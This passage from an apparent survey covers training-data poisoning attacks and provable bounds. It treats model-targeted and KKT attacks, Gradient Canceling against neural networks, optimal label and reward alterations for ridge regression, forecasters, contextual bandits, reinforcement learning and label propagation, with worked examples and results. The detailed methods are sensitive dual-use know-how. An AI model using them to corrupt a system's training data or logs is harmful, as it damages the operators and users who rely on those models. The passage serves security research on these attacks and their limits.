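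A further extension concerns attackers who watch the model as it learns. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, consider a learner that updates its parameters after every new data point. With probability $\varepsilon$, the point comes from an attacker who has seen everything so far and adapts to it. The attacker wants the long-run average of some loss $J(\theta)$ to be high. Bose and colleagues prove that, for any function $h$ of the parameters, this average is at most

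$$\sup_{\theta,\; z}\; \Big\{ J(\theta) + \mathbb{E}\big[h(\theta')\big] - h(\theta) \Big\},$$

where $z$ is the attacker's next point and $\theta'$ the updated parameters. In the long run, the distribution of the parameters settles down, so $h(\theta')$ and $h(\theta)$ have the same average and cancel. The average of $J$ therefore equals the average of the expression in braces, which cannot exceed its largest value. The function $h$ plays the role that $\theta$ plays in $U(\theta)$: any choice gives a valid bound, and a good choice gives a tight one.

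One example is a learner that keeps a running estimate of a mean, with the update $\theta' = (1-\eta)\theta + \eta z$. The clean data has a mean of 0.4. The attacker supplies 5% of the points, each between 0 and 1, and tries to push the estimate up. With $J(\theta) = \theta$ and $h(\theta) = \theta/\eta$, the terms in $\theta$ cancel and the expression in braces becomes $0.05z + 0.95 \times 0.4$, which is at most 0.43. An attacker who always sends 1 achieves exactly this value, so watching the learner gives no advantage in this case.

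In general, the attacker's problem has infinitely many variables, and the bound is guaranteed to be tight only if strong duality also holds. Bose and colleagues computed bounds for mean estimation and linear classifiers, and left broader classes of learner to future work. Unlike the algorithm for fixed datasets, their theorem gives a bound without an attack.

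## Reaching a chosen model with a provable number of points

The minimax method fixes the attacker's budget and bounds the damage. One can instead fix the model the attacker wants the learner to end up with and ask how few poisoned points are needed. For convex learners, *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks* (Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2020) presents an attack that provably approaches the chosen model, and separately proves a lower bound on the number of points any attack needs.

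Choosing a target model in advance makes the attacker's problem much easier. Normally the attacker has to train a model to find out what effect a poisoned dataset has. Once the target $\theta^*$ is fixed, the attacker only has to check whether $\theta^*$ minimises the training loss, and for a convex loss they can check this using the gradient at $\theta^*$.

To write this down, it helps to fold the regulariser into the loss of each point $z = (x,y)$:

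$$\phi(\theta; z) = \ell(\theta; x, y) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2 .$$

Let $\Phi(\theta)$ be the sum of $\phi$ over the $n$ clean points. With poisoned points $z_1, \dots, z_k$, the learner minimises $\Phi(\theta) + \sum_i \phi(\theta; z_i)$. If the loss is smooth and convex, the target is a minimum exactly when

$$\nabla\Phi(\theta^*) + \sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla\phi(\theta^*; z_i) = 0 .$$

The first term is a fixed vector that represents the clean data's pull on the model away from the target. The attacker has to find points whose gradients cancel this vector.

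An attacker can also choose a target model to suit almost any goal. The minimax attack only works for indiscriminate attacks, but a model-targeted attack can focus on one subpopulation if the attacker chooses a target model that misclassifies everyone in it.

### Two locations are enough

Mei and Zhu introduced target models into poisoning in 2015. According to Suya and colleagues, Mei and Zhu used the KKT conditions to replace the learner's inner problem with equations, then searched for poisoned points by following gradients, which can end in a poor local optimum. The KKT attack of Koh and colleagues starts from the same conditions but needs a much smaller search. Its targets are the decoy parameters also used in the min-max attack.

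A theorem limits how many distinct points an attack needs, which makes the search smaller. Suppose the learner discards every point outside a fixed feasible set that is convex within each class, then trains a two-class SVM or a logistic regression. If some $k$ poisoned points make the learner learn $\theta$, then at most $k$ points at only two locations, one per class, can do the same.

For the hinge loss, most of the proof is an averaging argument. A poisoned point with positive loss contributes the gradient $-yx$, and one with zero loss contributes nothing. So the attacker can drop the points with zero loss and move the rest of each class to their average without changing the sum of the gradients. The average is in the feasible set because the set is convex. It still has positive loss, because its margin $y\theta^\top x$ is an average of margins that were all below 1. (The proof assumes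 that the weight of the regulariser does not depend on the number of points, so dropping some of them changes nothing else.)

With the logistic loss, the size of a point's gradient depends on its margin, so the number of copies has to change when the points move. The theorem therefore allows fractional copies, but an attacker can add only whole ones, and rounding may leave the learner slightly off target. The theorem also covers any other loss of the form $c(-y\theta^\top x)$ where $c$ is convex and increasing and the ratio $c''/c'$ never increases.

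The theorem reduces the number of locations but not necessarily the number of points, since the two piles together may be as large as the original attack. It also requires a fixed feasible set, so it does not cover filters fitted to the poisoned data, which change when the points move. Koh and colleagues argue that concentrated points tend to appear more normal under such filters, so the merged attack will probably still pass, but they do not prove it.

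With only two locations to find, the KKT attack solves

$$\min_{x_+,\,x_-,\,\varepsilon_+,\,\varepsilon_-} \Big\| \tfrac{1}{n}\nabla\Phi(\theta^*) + \varepsilon_+ \nabla\phi(\theta^*; x_+, +1) + \varepsilon_- \nabla\phi(\theta^*; x_-, -1) \Big\|^2 , \qquad \varepsilon_+ + \varepsilon_- = \varepsilon .$$

A minimum of zero means the attack reaches the target exactly. For an SVM, this problem is convex once the split between the two classes is fixed, and Koh and colleagues tried seven splits for each decoy. On Enron, their attack took 27 seconds to reach 17% test error, while the influence attack took 286 minutes and required a GPU. On IMDB, which was too large for the influence attack, their attack reached 27.8% test error.

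The decoy need not be reachable, since Koh and colleagues found that aiming at an ambitious decoy and missing sometimes did more damage than hitting an unambitious one. But the KKT attack comes with no guarantee about how many points a decoy requires. Suya and colleagues think the attack goes wrong in practice because it often tries to reproduce the decoy exactly with far fewer points than that takes.

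### An attack that converges to the target

The attack by Suya and colleagues gives up on hitting the target exactly and approaches it one point at a time:

1. Train a model $\theta_i$ on the clean data and the poisoned points found so far.
2. Find the permitted point $z_i$ with the largest loss difference $\ell(\theta_i; z) - \ell(\theta^*; z)$.
3. Add it to the training set and repeat.

The minimax attack picks the point that the current model fits worst. If the attack subtracts the target model's loss, it instead picks a point that the current model fits badly and the target model fits well, so training on that point favours the target. The attacker can stop when the budget runs out, when accuracy has fallen far enough, or when the model is close enough to the target.

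"Close" here means a small loss-based distance, which is the largest loss difference over all permitted points:

$$D(\theta, \theta^*) = \max_{z}\; \big[\ell(\theta; z) - \ell(\theta^*; z)\big].$$

If this distance is small, $\theta$ does not do much worse than the target on any point. It might still do much better than the target on some points, so the distance is not symmetric. For the hinge loss with unrestricted features, however, a small distance means the parameters are also close. If the absolute values of each model's parameters sum to at most $r$, then a distance of $\epsilon$ means the parameters differ by at most $r\epsilon$ in total.

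The convergence theorem says that after $T$ rounds, at least one of the models trained along the way satisfies

$$D(\theta_i, \theta^*) \;\le\; \frac{\alpha(T) + \Phi(\theta^*) - \Phi(\theta_c)}{\gamma\, T},$$

where $\theta_c$ is the model trained on clean data, $\alpha(T)$ is a bound on regret, and $\gamma$ is a positive constant. A target that fits the clean data nearly as well as $\theta_c$ does is therefore cheaper to approach. This supports the heuristic of choosing decoys with low clean loss.

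The proof again uses online learning. Round 0 reveals the loss function $\Phi$, and each later round reveals $\phi(\cdot\,; z_i)$. An online learner that always plays the minimiser of everything revealed so far, a strategy called follow-the-leader, plays exactly the models $\theta_i$ from step 1. Over all rounds it does worse than the fixed choice $\theta^*$ by at most $\alpha(T)$. No choice in round 0 can have a lower loss than $\Phi(\theta_c)$, so

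$$\sum_{i=1}^{T} \big[\phi(\theta_i; z_i) - \phi(\theta^*; z_i)\big] \;\le\; \alpha(T) + \Phi(\theta^*) - \Phi(\theta_c).$$

Because $z_i$ maximises the loss difference, each term on the left equals $D(\theta_i, \theta^*)$ plus the difference between the two models' regularisers. This difference is negative when $\theta_i$ has smaller parameters than the target, so a term could be small even when the distance is large. To prevent this, the published version of the paper assumes that some dataset would produce the target even under a slightly stronger regulariser, $(1+\delta)\lambda$ instead of $\lambda$. Each term is then at least $\gamma = \delta/(1+\delta)$ times the distance. Dividing by $\gamma T$ bounds the average distance, and therefore also the smallest.

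If the regularised loss is strongly convex and the gradients are bounded, $\alpha(T)$ grows only like $\log T$, and the distance shrinks at least as fast as $\log T / T$, where $T$ is the number of points. The abstract of the 2020 version gives a rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$, which is a weaker but compatible upper bound. Going from 1,000 to 4,000 points halves $1/\sqrt{T}$ but cuts $\log T / T$ by 70%. The published abstract of Suya and colleagues no longer mentions the square-root rate. Strong convexity matters more than the exact rate, because without it the model can change drastically from one round to the next and the attack may never converge.

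For example, suppose a learner estimates the mean of 100 clean numbers whose mean is 0, using squared loss $(\theta - x)^2$ and no regulariser. The attacker wants the estimate to be exactly 0.1 and may add numbers between $-1$ and 1. While the estimate is below 0.1, the point with the largest loss difference is 1, so the attack keeps adding 1s. After 11 of them, the estimate is $11/111 \approx 0.0991$, and the loss-based distance has fallen from 0.19 to 0.0016. The twelfth raises the estimate to 0.107. The attack then alternates between adding $-1$ and 1, and reaches exactly 0.1 after 20 points in total. Twelve numbers equal to 0.933 would also give a mean of 0.1, so the attack uses more points than necessary.

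### How many points every attack needs

Whether even fewer than twelve would do is a question for the lower bound. Suya and colleagues prove that any attack that produces $\theta^*$ exactly needs at least

$$\frac{\Phi(\theta^*) - \Phi(\theta)}{\max_z\,[\phi(\theta; z) - \phi(\theta^*; z)]}$$

points, for every comparison model $\theta$ that makes the denominator positive. The numerator is the advantage that $\theta$ has over the target on the clean data. The denominator is the most that one poisoned point can do to reverse it.

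The proof takes two lines. Suppose $k$ poisoned points make the learner choose $\theta^*$. Then $\theta^*$ has a total loss no higher than that of $\theta$:

$$\Phi(\theta^*) + \sum_{i=1}^{k}\phi(\theta^*; z_i) \;\le\; \Phi(\theta) + \sum_{i=1}^{k}\phi(\theta; z_i).$$

Rearranging gives $\Phi(\theta^*) - \Phi(\theta) \le \sum_i [\phi(\theta; z_i) - \phi(\theta^*; z_i)]$, and the right-hand side is at most $k$ times the denominator. The proof does not use convexity, but it assumes the learner finds the global minimum of its training loss. An earlier lower bound, by Ma and colleagues in 2019, applied only to learners trained with differential privacy, which limits the influence of each training point but somewhat reduces accuracy.

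For the estimated mean, $\Phi(\theta^*) - \Phi(\theta) = 100\,(0.01 - \theta^2)$. When $\theta$ is below 0.1, the poisoned point that helps the target most is $x = 1$, and the denominator is $(0.1 - \theta)(1.9 - \theta)$. The factor $0.1 - \theta$ cancels, which leaves

$$\frac{100\,(0.1 + \theta)}{1.9 - \theta}.$$

Comparing the target with the clean estimate, $\theta = 0$, gives a lower bound of $10/1.9 \approx 5.26$, so the attack needs at least six points. At $\theta = 0.05$ the bound is 8.11, and as $\theta$ approaches 0.1 it approaches $20/1.8 \approx 11.11$. This limit is exact if fractional points are allowed, since $k$ copies of 1 give a mean of 0.1 when $k/(100+k) = 0.1$, or $k = 11.11$. With whole points, the attack needs at least 12, so the attack that uses twelve copies of 0.933 is optimal.

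For every convex loss, the bound improves as $\theta$ moves in a straight line towards $\theta^*$. Convexity guarantees that the numerator shrinks at most in proportion to the remaining distance and the denominator at least in proportion, so the ratio can only rise. A distant comparison model still gives a valid bound, but one that may be far too low.

In practice, Suya and colleagues compare the target with each model their attack trains and keep the highest bound. In the example, the model after 11 rounds gives a bound of 11.06, which proves that at least twelve points are necessary. They tested this on SVMs with three datasets and no outlier filters. On Adult, a census dataset for predicting whether a person has a high income, the attacker wanted the model to misclassify everyone in a chosen cluster of low-income people. On MNIST-1-7 and Dogfish, the target models had overall test error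 near a chosen level.

| Dataset | Attacker's goal | Points used | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | first cluster | 1,866 | 1,667 |
| Adult | second cluster | 2,097 | 1,831 |
| Adult | third cluster | 2,163 | 1,863 |
| MNIST-1-7 | 5% error | 1,737 | 874 |
| MNIST-1-7 | 10% error | 5,458 | 3,850 |
| MNIST-1-7 | 15% error | 6,192 | 4,904 |
| Dogfish | 10% error | 32 | 15 |
| Dogfish | 20% error | 89 | 45 |
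| Dogfish | 30% error | 169 | 83 |

The attack stops near the original target, but the theorem covers only exact reproduction of a model, so each lower bound is for the model the attack produced. On Adult, the attack used at most about 16% more points than the bound, so it was close to optimal for that model. On Dogfish it used about twice as many points as the bound, and on MNIST-1-7 between 1.3 and 2 times as many.

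Those gaps could come from a wasteful attack or from a loose bound. Suya and colleagues lean towards the first explanation because the bound peaks partway through a run and more rounds do not raise it. This is weak evidence because it shows only that the later models are worse comparisons, and moving any of the models straight towards the target might have raised the bound. The true minimum number of points for the first MNIST-1-7 target could be from 874 to 1,737.

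The table has no rows for logistic regression, because the lower bound is valid only if its denominator is the true maximum over all permitted points. For the hinge loss, the difference between two losses is piecewise linear in $x$, and a solver can find the maximum on each piece. The difference between two logistic losses is not concave, so Suya and colleagues had to use a local search, which may miss the maximum. If it does, the denominator is too small and the computed bound is too high, possibly higher than the number of points that would suffice. An imperfect search harms the attack itself much less. With 1,630 points on the second Adult cluster, the attack cut the accuracy of logistic regression there to 0.5%, while the KKT attack with the same number of points left it at 95.8%.

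If the loss difference has no maximum, the bound is zero. Suya and colleagues point out that even this bound is informative, since the attacker may then need only a single point.

Like the convergence theorem, the lower bound applies only to the chosen target model. Even if one model that misclassifies the first Adult cluster requires at least 1,667 poisoning points, another model that misclassifies the same cluster might require only 200.

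### A threshold on the poisoning fraction

Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, asked whether some target models cannot be reached below a certain fraction of poison, even if the attacker may put points anywhere. Least-squares regression has no such threshold. A point's influence on the fit grows without limit as the point moves farther away, so any positive fraction of poison can produce any target. For most classifiers, some targets do require a minimum fraction.

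To see why, take logistic regression without a regulariser and multiply the gradient condition by $\theta^*$. A point with margin $m = y\,\theta^{*\top}x$ under the target then contributes

$$-\frac{m}{1+e^{m}} .$$

Points that the target misclassifies have negative margins, and their contributions are positive with no upper bound. Points that it classifies correctly contribute negative amounts, with a minimum of $-0.278$ at a margin of about 1.28. Moving a point beyond that margin does not help the attacker, because the target then fits it so well that its gradient shrinks.

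Let $c$ be the average contribution of the clean points. If $c$ is positive, the poisoned points have to cancel it at a rate of at most 0.278 each, so the poisoning fraction must be at least

$$\tau = \frac{c}{0.278} .$$

If $c$ is negative, the poisoned points need positive contributions, which have no limit, so any fraction above zero is enough. When the attacker may use any features, the condition is also sufficient, because the attacker can place every poisoned point on the line through the origin along the clean gradient. All the gradients are then multiples of one vector, and only one number has to match. With a restricted feasible set, $\tau$ is still a valid lower bound but may be too low.

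Lu and colleagues remark that the earlier lower bound is hard to compute even for logistic regression, but their threshold is an easily computed special case of it. Comparing the target $\theta^*$ with a slightly shrunken copy, $(1-t)\theta^*$, gives a bound that approaches $\tau n$ points as $t$ goes to zero. The loss difference between these two models depends only on the margin, so maximizing it is a one-variable problem.

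The threshold can vary widely between targets with the same error rate. Suppose every clean point has $x = 1$ and $y = +1$, and the model is a single number. The targets $\theta^* = -1$ and $\theta^* = -0.01$ both misclassify every clean point. For $\theta^* = -1$, $c = 1/(1+e^{-1}) \approx 0.731$ and $\tau \approx 2.63$, so the attacker needs more than two and a half poisoned points for every clean one. For $\theta^* = -0.01$, the threshold is only 0.018. However, the poisoned points for this second target need a margin of about 1.28. Because $\theta^*$ is so small, they must lie about 128 times as far from the origin as the clean data, and an outlier filter would normally remove them.

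Lu and colleagues tested the threshold on a synthetic two-dimensional dataset, using a grid of target models that all had zero accuracy. For each target, their attack reduced logistic regression's accuracy from 100% to 0% once the poisoning fraction reached the threshold, but not at lower fractions.

That attack, Gradient Canceling, is a more general KKT attack. It uses a random sample of clean points as the initial poisoned points, then moves them by gradient descent to reduce the squared length of the sum of the clean and poisoned gradients at the target. It keeps the labels fixed and works with any differentiable loss, including that of a neural network. Minimising this length is a convex problem over all possible distributions of poisoned points, but generally not over the positions of a fixed number of points, so the attack can fail even when the target is reachable.

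### What a zero gradient means for a neural network

A neural network ends in a linear layer that produces one score per class. For the target to be a minimum, the gradient must be zero in every layer, including this one, so applying the argument above to the final layer alone gives a necessary condition for networks. With more than two classes, each poisoned point can cancel more than 0.278, which lowers the threshold. The threshold is about 4 times lower for ten classes and about 11 times lower for the 200 classes of the image dataset TinyImageNet.

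Each point contributes a rank-one matrix to the final layer's gradient, so the attack needs at least as many distinct points as the rank of the clean gradient matrix. The two-point theorem therefore does not apply here.

For targets, Lu and colleagues used an algorithm that damages a trained network by overwriting its parameters directly, within a limit on how far they may move. They then ran Gradient Canceling, retrained each model from scratch on the clean and poisoned data, and measured the accuracy lost, in percentage points:

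| Model and dataset | Target model | 3% poison | 10% poison | 100% poison | Earlier attack, 3% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 70.9 | 23.0 | 63.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 |
| Three-layer network, MNIST | 20.0 | 6.1 | 9.8 | 12.1 | 1.5 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 24.8 | 9.6 | 20.1 | 23.8 | 1.1 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 21.7 | 13.7 | 16.4 | 18.3 | 5.5 |
| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | 24.8 | 13.2 | 16.1 | 20.2 | 4.4 |

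The comparison shows that the earlier attack, from *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, was far from optimal. But the new figures are somewhat inflated, because the poisoned images could contain values outside the range of real ones. When Lu and colleagues clipped the MNIST images to that range, the convolutional network lost 5.9 points at 3% poison instead of 9.6, and logistic regression lost 11.3 instead of about 23.

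They report thresholds between 0.98 and 2.48 for these targets, and at those fractions the retrained models lost nearly as much accuracy as the targets. But these numbers come from the two-class formula, which they preferred because it predicted the results better. The proved thresholds are 4 or 11 times lower, at roughly 0.25 for the convolutional network, 0.3 for ResNet-18 and 0.1 for ResNet-34.

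Below a proved threshold, the learner cannot reach the target model, but the threshold gives little information about how much damage an attack can do. For logistic regression on all ten digits, the proved minimum poisoning fraction is about 0.29. No attack can produce the target model at a fraction of 0.1, but Gradient Canceling caused 63.8 of the target's 70.9 points of damage at that fraction, so it must have led the learner to another model almost as bad.

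The impossibility result is nevertheless unusually strong for neural networks. It assumes only that training continues until the gradient vanishes, not that it finds the global minimum. The threshold depends on the target only through the scores that the target gives to the clean data, so rearranging the network's parameters without changing those scores leaves the threshold unchanged. Shrinking all the scores lowers the threshold, as in the one-parameter example, even though the predictions stay the same.

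Above the threshold, there is no comparable guarantee for the attacker. If Gradient Canceling drives the gradient at the target exactly to zero, the target provably minimises the training loss for logistic regression. For a neural network, the target may be a saddle point or one of many minima, and training from a fresh start may end at a different model. Lu and colleagues mention that their definition of a reachable model could include requirements on curvature or stability, but they do not add them. Their retrained networks lost about as much accuracy as the targets, which is good evidence that the attack works but does not show that training arrived at the same model.

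## Attacks that reduce to a solvable convex problem

An attacker who alters labels instead of adding points can sometimes solve the bilevel problem exactly in polynomial time. This takes more than a training loss that is convex in the parameters, because the attacker's objective usually still isn't convex in the poisoned data. *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* (Solla and Royset, 2026) gives a general method for bilevel problems with a convex inner problem, but proves convergence only to stationary points, which may not be global optima. Exact solutions need extra structure, which most often comes from squared loss. With squared loss, the trained parameters are a linear function of the labels, so the attacker can compute the effect of a label change by matrix multiplication instead of retraining.

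### Moving one prediction of a ridge regression

Put the training features in the rows of a matrix $X$ and the labels in a vector $y$. Ridge regression minimises $\|X\theta - y\|^2 + \lambda\|\theta\|^2$. Setting the gradient to zero gives $X^\top(X\theta - y) + \lambda\theta = 0$, so

$$\hat\theta = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top y .$$

The matrix in front of $y$ depends only on the features. If the attacker adds $\delta$ to the labels, the prediction for a chosen input $x^*$ therefore changes by

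$$a^\top \delta, \qquad a = X (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} x^* .$$

The entry $a_i$ is the amount by which the prediction moves when label $i$ rises by one.

Suppose the attacker wants to move the prediction by $\Delta$ with the smallest possible $\|\delta\|$. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, $|a^\top\delta| \le \|a\|\,\|\delta\|$, so every successful attack satisfies

$$\|\delta\| \ge \frac{|\Delta|}{\|a\|} .$$

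The attack $\delta = \Delta\, a / \|a\|^2$ moves the prediction by exactly $\Delta$. Its length, $|\Delta| / \|a\|$, equals the lower bound from the inequality, which proves that the attack is optimal.

For example, if there are four training points at $x = 1$, with $\lambda = 1$, $x^* = 1$ and $\Delta = 1$, then $X^\top X + \lambda = 5$, every $a_i$ is 0.2, and $\|a\| = 0.4$. No attack shorter than $1/0.4 = 2.5$ can work. An attack that raises each label by 1.25 has length 2.5. It raises the sum of the labels by 5, which moves the prediction by $0.2 \times 5 = 1$.

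The best attack depends on how one measures its size. If size is the total absolute change, the smallest attack puts the whole change on a label with the largest $|a_i|$. In the example all four $|a_i|$ are equal, so raising one label by 5 is the same size as raising four labels by 1.25 each.

Limits on individual labels are also easy to include. If no label may move by more than 1, the prediction can move by at most 0.8, so the attacker cannot achieve the goal. These limits are linear constraints on $\delta$, and requirements on further predictions or on the parameters themselves are too. Minimising $\|\delta\|^2$ under linear constraints is a convex quadratic programme, which standard solvers solve to global optimality. The problem no longer has this form if the attacker may alter features, because the zero-gradient condition then contains products of unknown features and unknown parameters,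 which make it nonlinear.

### Forecasts from altered histories

In *Data Poisoning Attacks against Autoregressive Models*, Alfeld, Zhu and Barford (2016) used the same algebra to attack forecasting models. A linear autoregressive model predicts the next value in a series as a weighted sum of the last few values. In their running example, the forecast for each day is 0.5 times the previous day's value minus 0.6 times the value from two days before. If Monday's value is 1 and Tuesday's is 2, the forecasts for Wednesday, Thursday and Friday are 0.4, $-1$ and $-0.74$.

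The Friday forecast uses the two earlier forecasts, and substituting their formulas gives 0.21 times Monday's value minus 0.475 times Tuesday's. Every forecast is a linear function of the history. An attacker who wants to minimise the squared error between the forecasts and a target series is therefore minimising a convex quadratic function of the alterations. With hard limits on the alterations, this is a quadratic programme. With a quadratic penalty on them instead, it has a closed-form solution.

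In tests on 1,000 random models, the optimal attack did much better than a greedy attack or the best of 100 random ones. Alfeld and colleagues also fitted a model to US natural gas prices for 2014. One attacker could only raise past values, by 0.1 in total, and wanted two spikes of 0.15 in a ten-day forecast. The optimal attack came close on both. A second attacker with the same limits wanted two dips and got close to only one. The attack minimized the attacker's weighted squared error, so no other permitted alteration would have achieved a lower error.

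This attacker changes only the values that a fixed model starts from, not the training data, despite the paper's title. *Attacking Data Transforming Learners at Training Time* (Alfeld, Vartanian and colleagues, 2019) studies the harder problem of altering the training data. Changing one value in a series changes the target of one training example and a feature of the next few, so the attacker cannot change labels alone. The paper uses projected gradient descent, which does not guarantee a global optimum.

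Two other papers study attacks on forecasters. Chen and Zhu (2019), in *State Attack on Autoregressive Models*, considered an attacker who must make alterations one step at a time, and solved the case of linear dynamics with a standard method from control theory. Anand and Pappas (2026) derived closed-form bounds on the error that an attacker can cause in a state-space forecaster while evading detection.

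### Rewards in a recommender's log

For a learner that fits rewards by least squares, rewards are simply labels. Suppose a news website logs a vector $x$ describing each visitor, the article it showed, and a reward of 1 for a click or 0 for no click. A learner that chooses articles for new visitors from such a log is a contextual bandit, and the articles are its arms. Ma, Jun and colleagues (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks in Contextual Bandits*, attacked a common type that fits a separate ridge regression to the rewards of each arm. It then picks the arm with the highest score,

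$$x^\top \hat\theta_a + b_a(x),$$

where the bonus $b_a(x)$ is larger for arms with little data on similar visitors. The attacker edits the recorded rewards overnight, before the website updates its model, and wants visitors of type $x^*$ to see article $a^*$.

The bonus depends on which visitors saw which articles, not on the rewards, so the attacker cannot change it. The rest of the score is linear in the rewards. Requiring $a^*$ to outscore every other arm therefore gives one linear inequality for each of those arms, and minimising the sum of squared changes to the rewards subject to these inequalities is a quadratic programme.

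If $a^*$ only has to score strictly higher, there is no smallest attack, because a slightly smaller one always exists. Ma and colleagues therefore require $a^*$ to win by a margin of at least $\epsilon$. The solution is exactly optimal for this stricter goal but slightly larger than necessary for the original one, by an amount that vanishes as $\epsilon$ shrinks to zero.

In one of their simulations, the five arms initially scored 0.204, 0.097, 0.959, 0.507 and 0.818 for the chosen visitor. The attacker wanted the second arm, which was the worst, to win by 0.001. The optimal attack raised its score to 0.605 and lowered the third and fifth to 0.604. It left the other two unchanged because they were already low enough. The attack's objective squares the changes, so large changes count disproportionately, and the attacker does better by lowering the rivals as well as raising the target.

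All 100 simulated attacks succeeded. The median length of the change was 0.26 times the length of the reward vector. This ratio does not measure how many rewards changed, although Ma and colleagues describe it as manipulating about 26% of the rewards.

The paper also characterises when an attack is impossible. The attack fails if, for some rival arm, $x^*$ is orthogonal to every past visitor who saw either the rival or the target, and the target's bonus does not beat the rival's by the margin. Orthogonality makes the predicted reward of both arms zero whatever rewards the log contains, so only the bonuses affect the choice between them. As the log grows, fewer visitor types meet the orthogonality condition, so the attacker can target more of them.

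Real clicks are harder to handle than simulated rewards because they can only be 0 or 1. Ma and colleagues allowed any value between 0 and 1, solved the resulting convex problem, and rounded the solution using 10,000 thresholds. They kept the successful attack with the fewest flips. In a log of 8,000 visits to Yahoo's front page, with 20 articles, they had to flip 82, 9 and 19 clicks to control what each of three types of visitor saw.

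These attacks work, but rounding removes the proof that they use the fewest flips. The relaxed minimum could still serve as a lower bound on the number of flips any attack with the same margin needs, because the sum of squared changes equals the number of flips when rewards are 0 or 1. Ma and colleagues report only the rounded counts, so the gap between those counts and the bound is unknown.

### Rewards that shape a whole policy

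In reinforcement learning, an action affects both the immediate reward and the next state. *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2019) considers a learner with a fixed log of states, actions, rewards and next states. The learner estimates transition probabilities $\hat P$ by counting and rewards $\hat R$ by averaging, then computes the best policy, a rule that assigns an action to each state. The attacker can change only the rewards and wants the learner to adopt a target policy $\pi^\dagger$.

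The averages are linear in the logged rewards, but the best policy is not. The learner computes the value of each action from

$$Q(s,a) = \hat R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\Big],$$

where the expectation is over the next state $s'$, with probabilities taken from $\hat P$, and $\gamma < 1$ discounts future rewards. The maximum makes the equation nonlinear. But if the attack succeeds, the target action attains the maximum in every state. The attacker can therefore replace $\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$ with $Q(s',\pi^\dagger(s'))$ and add the constraint

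$$Q(s,\pi^\dagger(s)) \ge Q(s,a) + \epsilon \quad \text{for every other action } a .$$

As with model-targeted attacks, choosing the result in advance removes the inner optimisation. The constraints are linear in the unknowns, so minimising any standard norm of the change is a convex problem. Ma and colleagues prove that this problem has a solution for every target policy.

Their smallest example has two states, A and B. Staying in either state earns 1, moving to the other earns 0, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9. The log has one entry for each action in each state. The attacker wants the learner always to move, with a margin of $\epsilon = 1$. The solver swaps the rewards, so that moving earns 1 and staying earns 0. Each of the four rewards changes by 1, so the change has a Euclidean norm of 2.

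The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality can certify this too. Write $V_A$ and $V_B$ for the values of the two states under the target policy. The constraint in state A is

$$\hat R(A,\text{move}) + 0.9\,V_B \;\ge\; \hat R(A,\text{stay}) + 0.9\,V_A + 1,$$

and the one in state B has A and B exchanged. Adding the two cancels the values. The two rewards for moving must therefore exceed the two for staying by at least 2 in total. They start out 2 lower, so increases for moving and reductions for staying must add up to at least 4. Four numbers that sum to 4 have a length of at least 2.

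For a margin of $\epsilon$, the same calculation gives a minimum cost of $1 + \epsilon$. The original goal requires only that moving be the best action, which is possible at any cost above 1, so the margin of 1 nearly doubled the cost. The convex problem is exact only for the margin the attacker chooses, and its solution is near-optimal for the original goal only if that margin is small.

Ma and colleagues also bound the minimum cost without solving the problem. Let $G$ be the largest amount by which a target action falls short of the required margin on clean data. If the log has $T$ entries and every state-action pair appears at least $m$ times, the minimum cost in the usual Euclidean norm lies between

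$$\tfrac12(1-\gamma)\,G\sqrt{m} \quad\text{and}\quad \tfrac12(1+\gamma)\,G\sqrt{T} .$$

In the two-state example, these bounds are 0.1 and 3.8. They are useful as a quick estimate but far too loose to certify an attack.

Minimising the total absolute change tends to concentrate the attack on a few rewards. In a small maze, Ma and colleagues found an optimal attack that altered only one reward, by 3.27. That reward was for an action at the goal, where the learner stays forever and can collect it repeatedly. The change made it worthwhile for the learner to reach the goal sooner by taking a shortcut through two cells with a penalty of 10 each.

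### A convex surrogate for control

Ma and colleagues applied the same approach to a linear quadratic regulator, a controller that steers a system while keeping a quadratic cost low. The learner fits the cost function to logged rewards and must keep the function's quadratic terms from being negative. Because of this constraint, the attacker cannot replace the fit with linear equations.

They therefore remove the constraint from the fit and require the unconstrained fit to satisfy it. The new problem is convex but excludes some attacks that would work. Their appendix illustrates this with a learner that minimises $(a+3)^2$ subject to $a \ge 0$ and gets $a = 0$. The unconstrained minimum is at $a = -3$, which violates the constraint, so the modified problem has no solution.

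This surrogate allows fewer solutions than the original problem, so its solution is a valid attack, but another attack may change the data less. In their abstract, Ma and colleagues claim guaranteed global optimality for both learners, but for the regulator the guarantee covers only the surrogate.

The surrogate attack still required only small changes to the data. In a simulation, the researchers redirected a vehicle to a different destination by changing 400 logged rewards. The vector of changes had a length of 0.73, compared with 112.94 for the rewards themselves. When they minimised total absolute change instead, altering 10 of the 400 rewards was enough.

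### The most squared damage within a budget

The attackers so far want to reach a goal with the smallest possible change to the training data. Other attackers want to do as much damage as possible within a fixed budget. Squared damage is convex in the label changes $\delta$, so an attacker maximising it can get stuck at a local maximum. But if the only constraint is a limit on $\|\delta\|$, the global maximum is still computable.

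*A Unified Framework for Data Poisoning Attack to Graph-based Semi-supervised Learning* (Liu, Si and colleagues, 2019) studied this problem for label propagation, which predicts the labels of many unlabelled points from a few labelled ones. Label propagation gives each pair of points a weight $S_{ij}$ that is larger for more similar points, then chooses predictions $\hat y$ that minimise $\sum_{i,j} S_{ij}(\hat y_i - \hat y_j)^2$ with the known labels held fixed. The solution $\hat y_u = K y_l$ is linear in the known labels $y_l$, where $\hat y_u$ holds the predictions for the unlabelled points and $K$ depends only on the features.

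Let $r$ be the vector of prediction errors before the attack. The attacker solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le d} \; \|K\delta + r\|^2 .$$

If the attacker does not know the true labels and wants only to move the predictions as far as possible, the problem no longer includes $r$. The best attack is then the top right singular vector of $K$, the direction $K$ stretches most, scaled to length $d$. With $r$ included, this is the trust-region problem from numerical optimisation.

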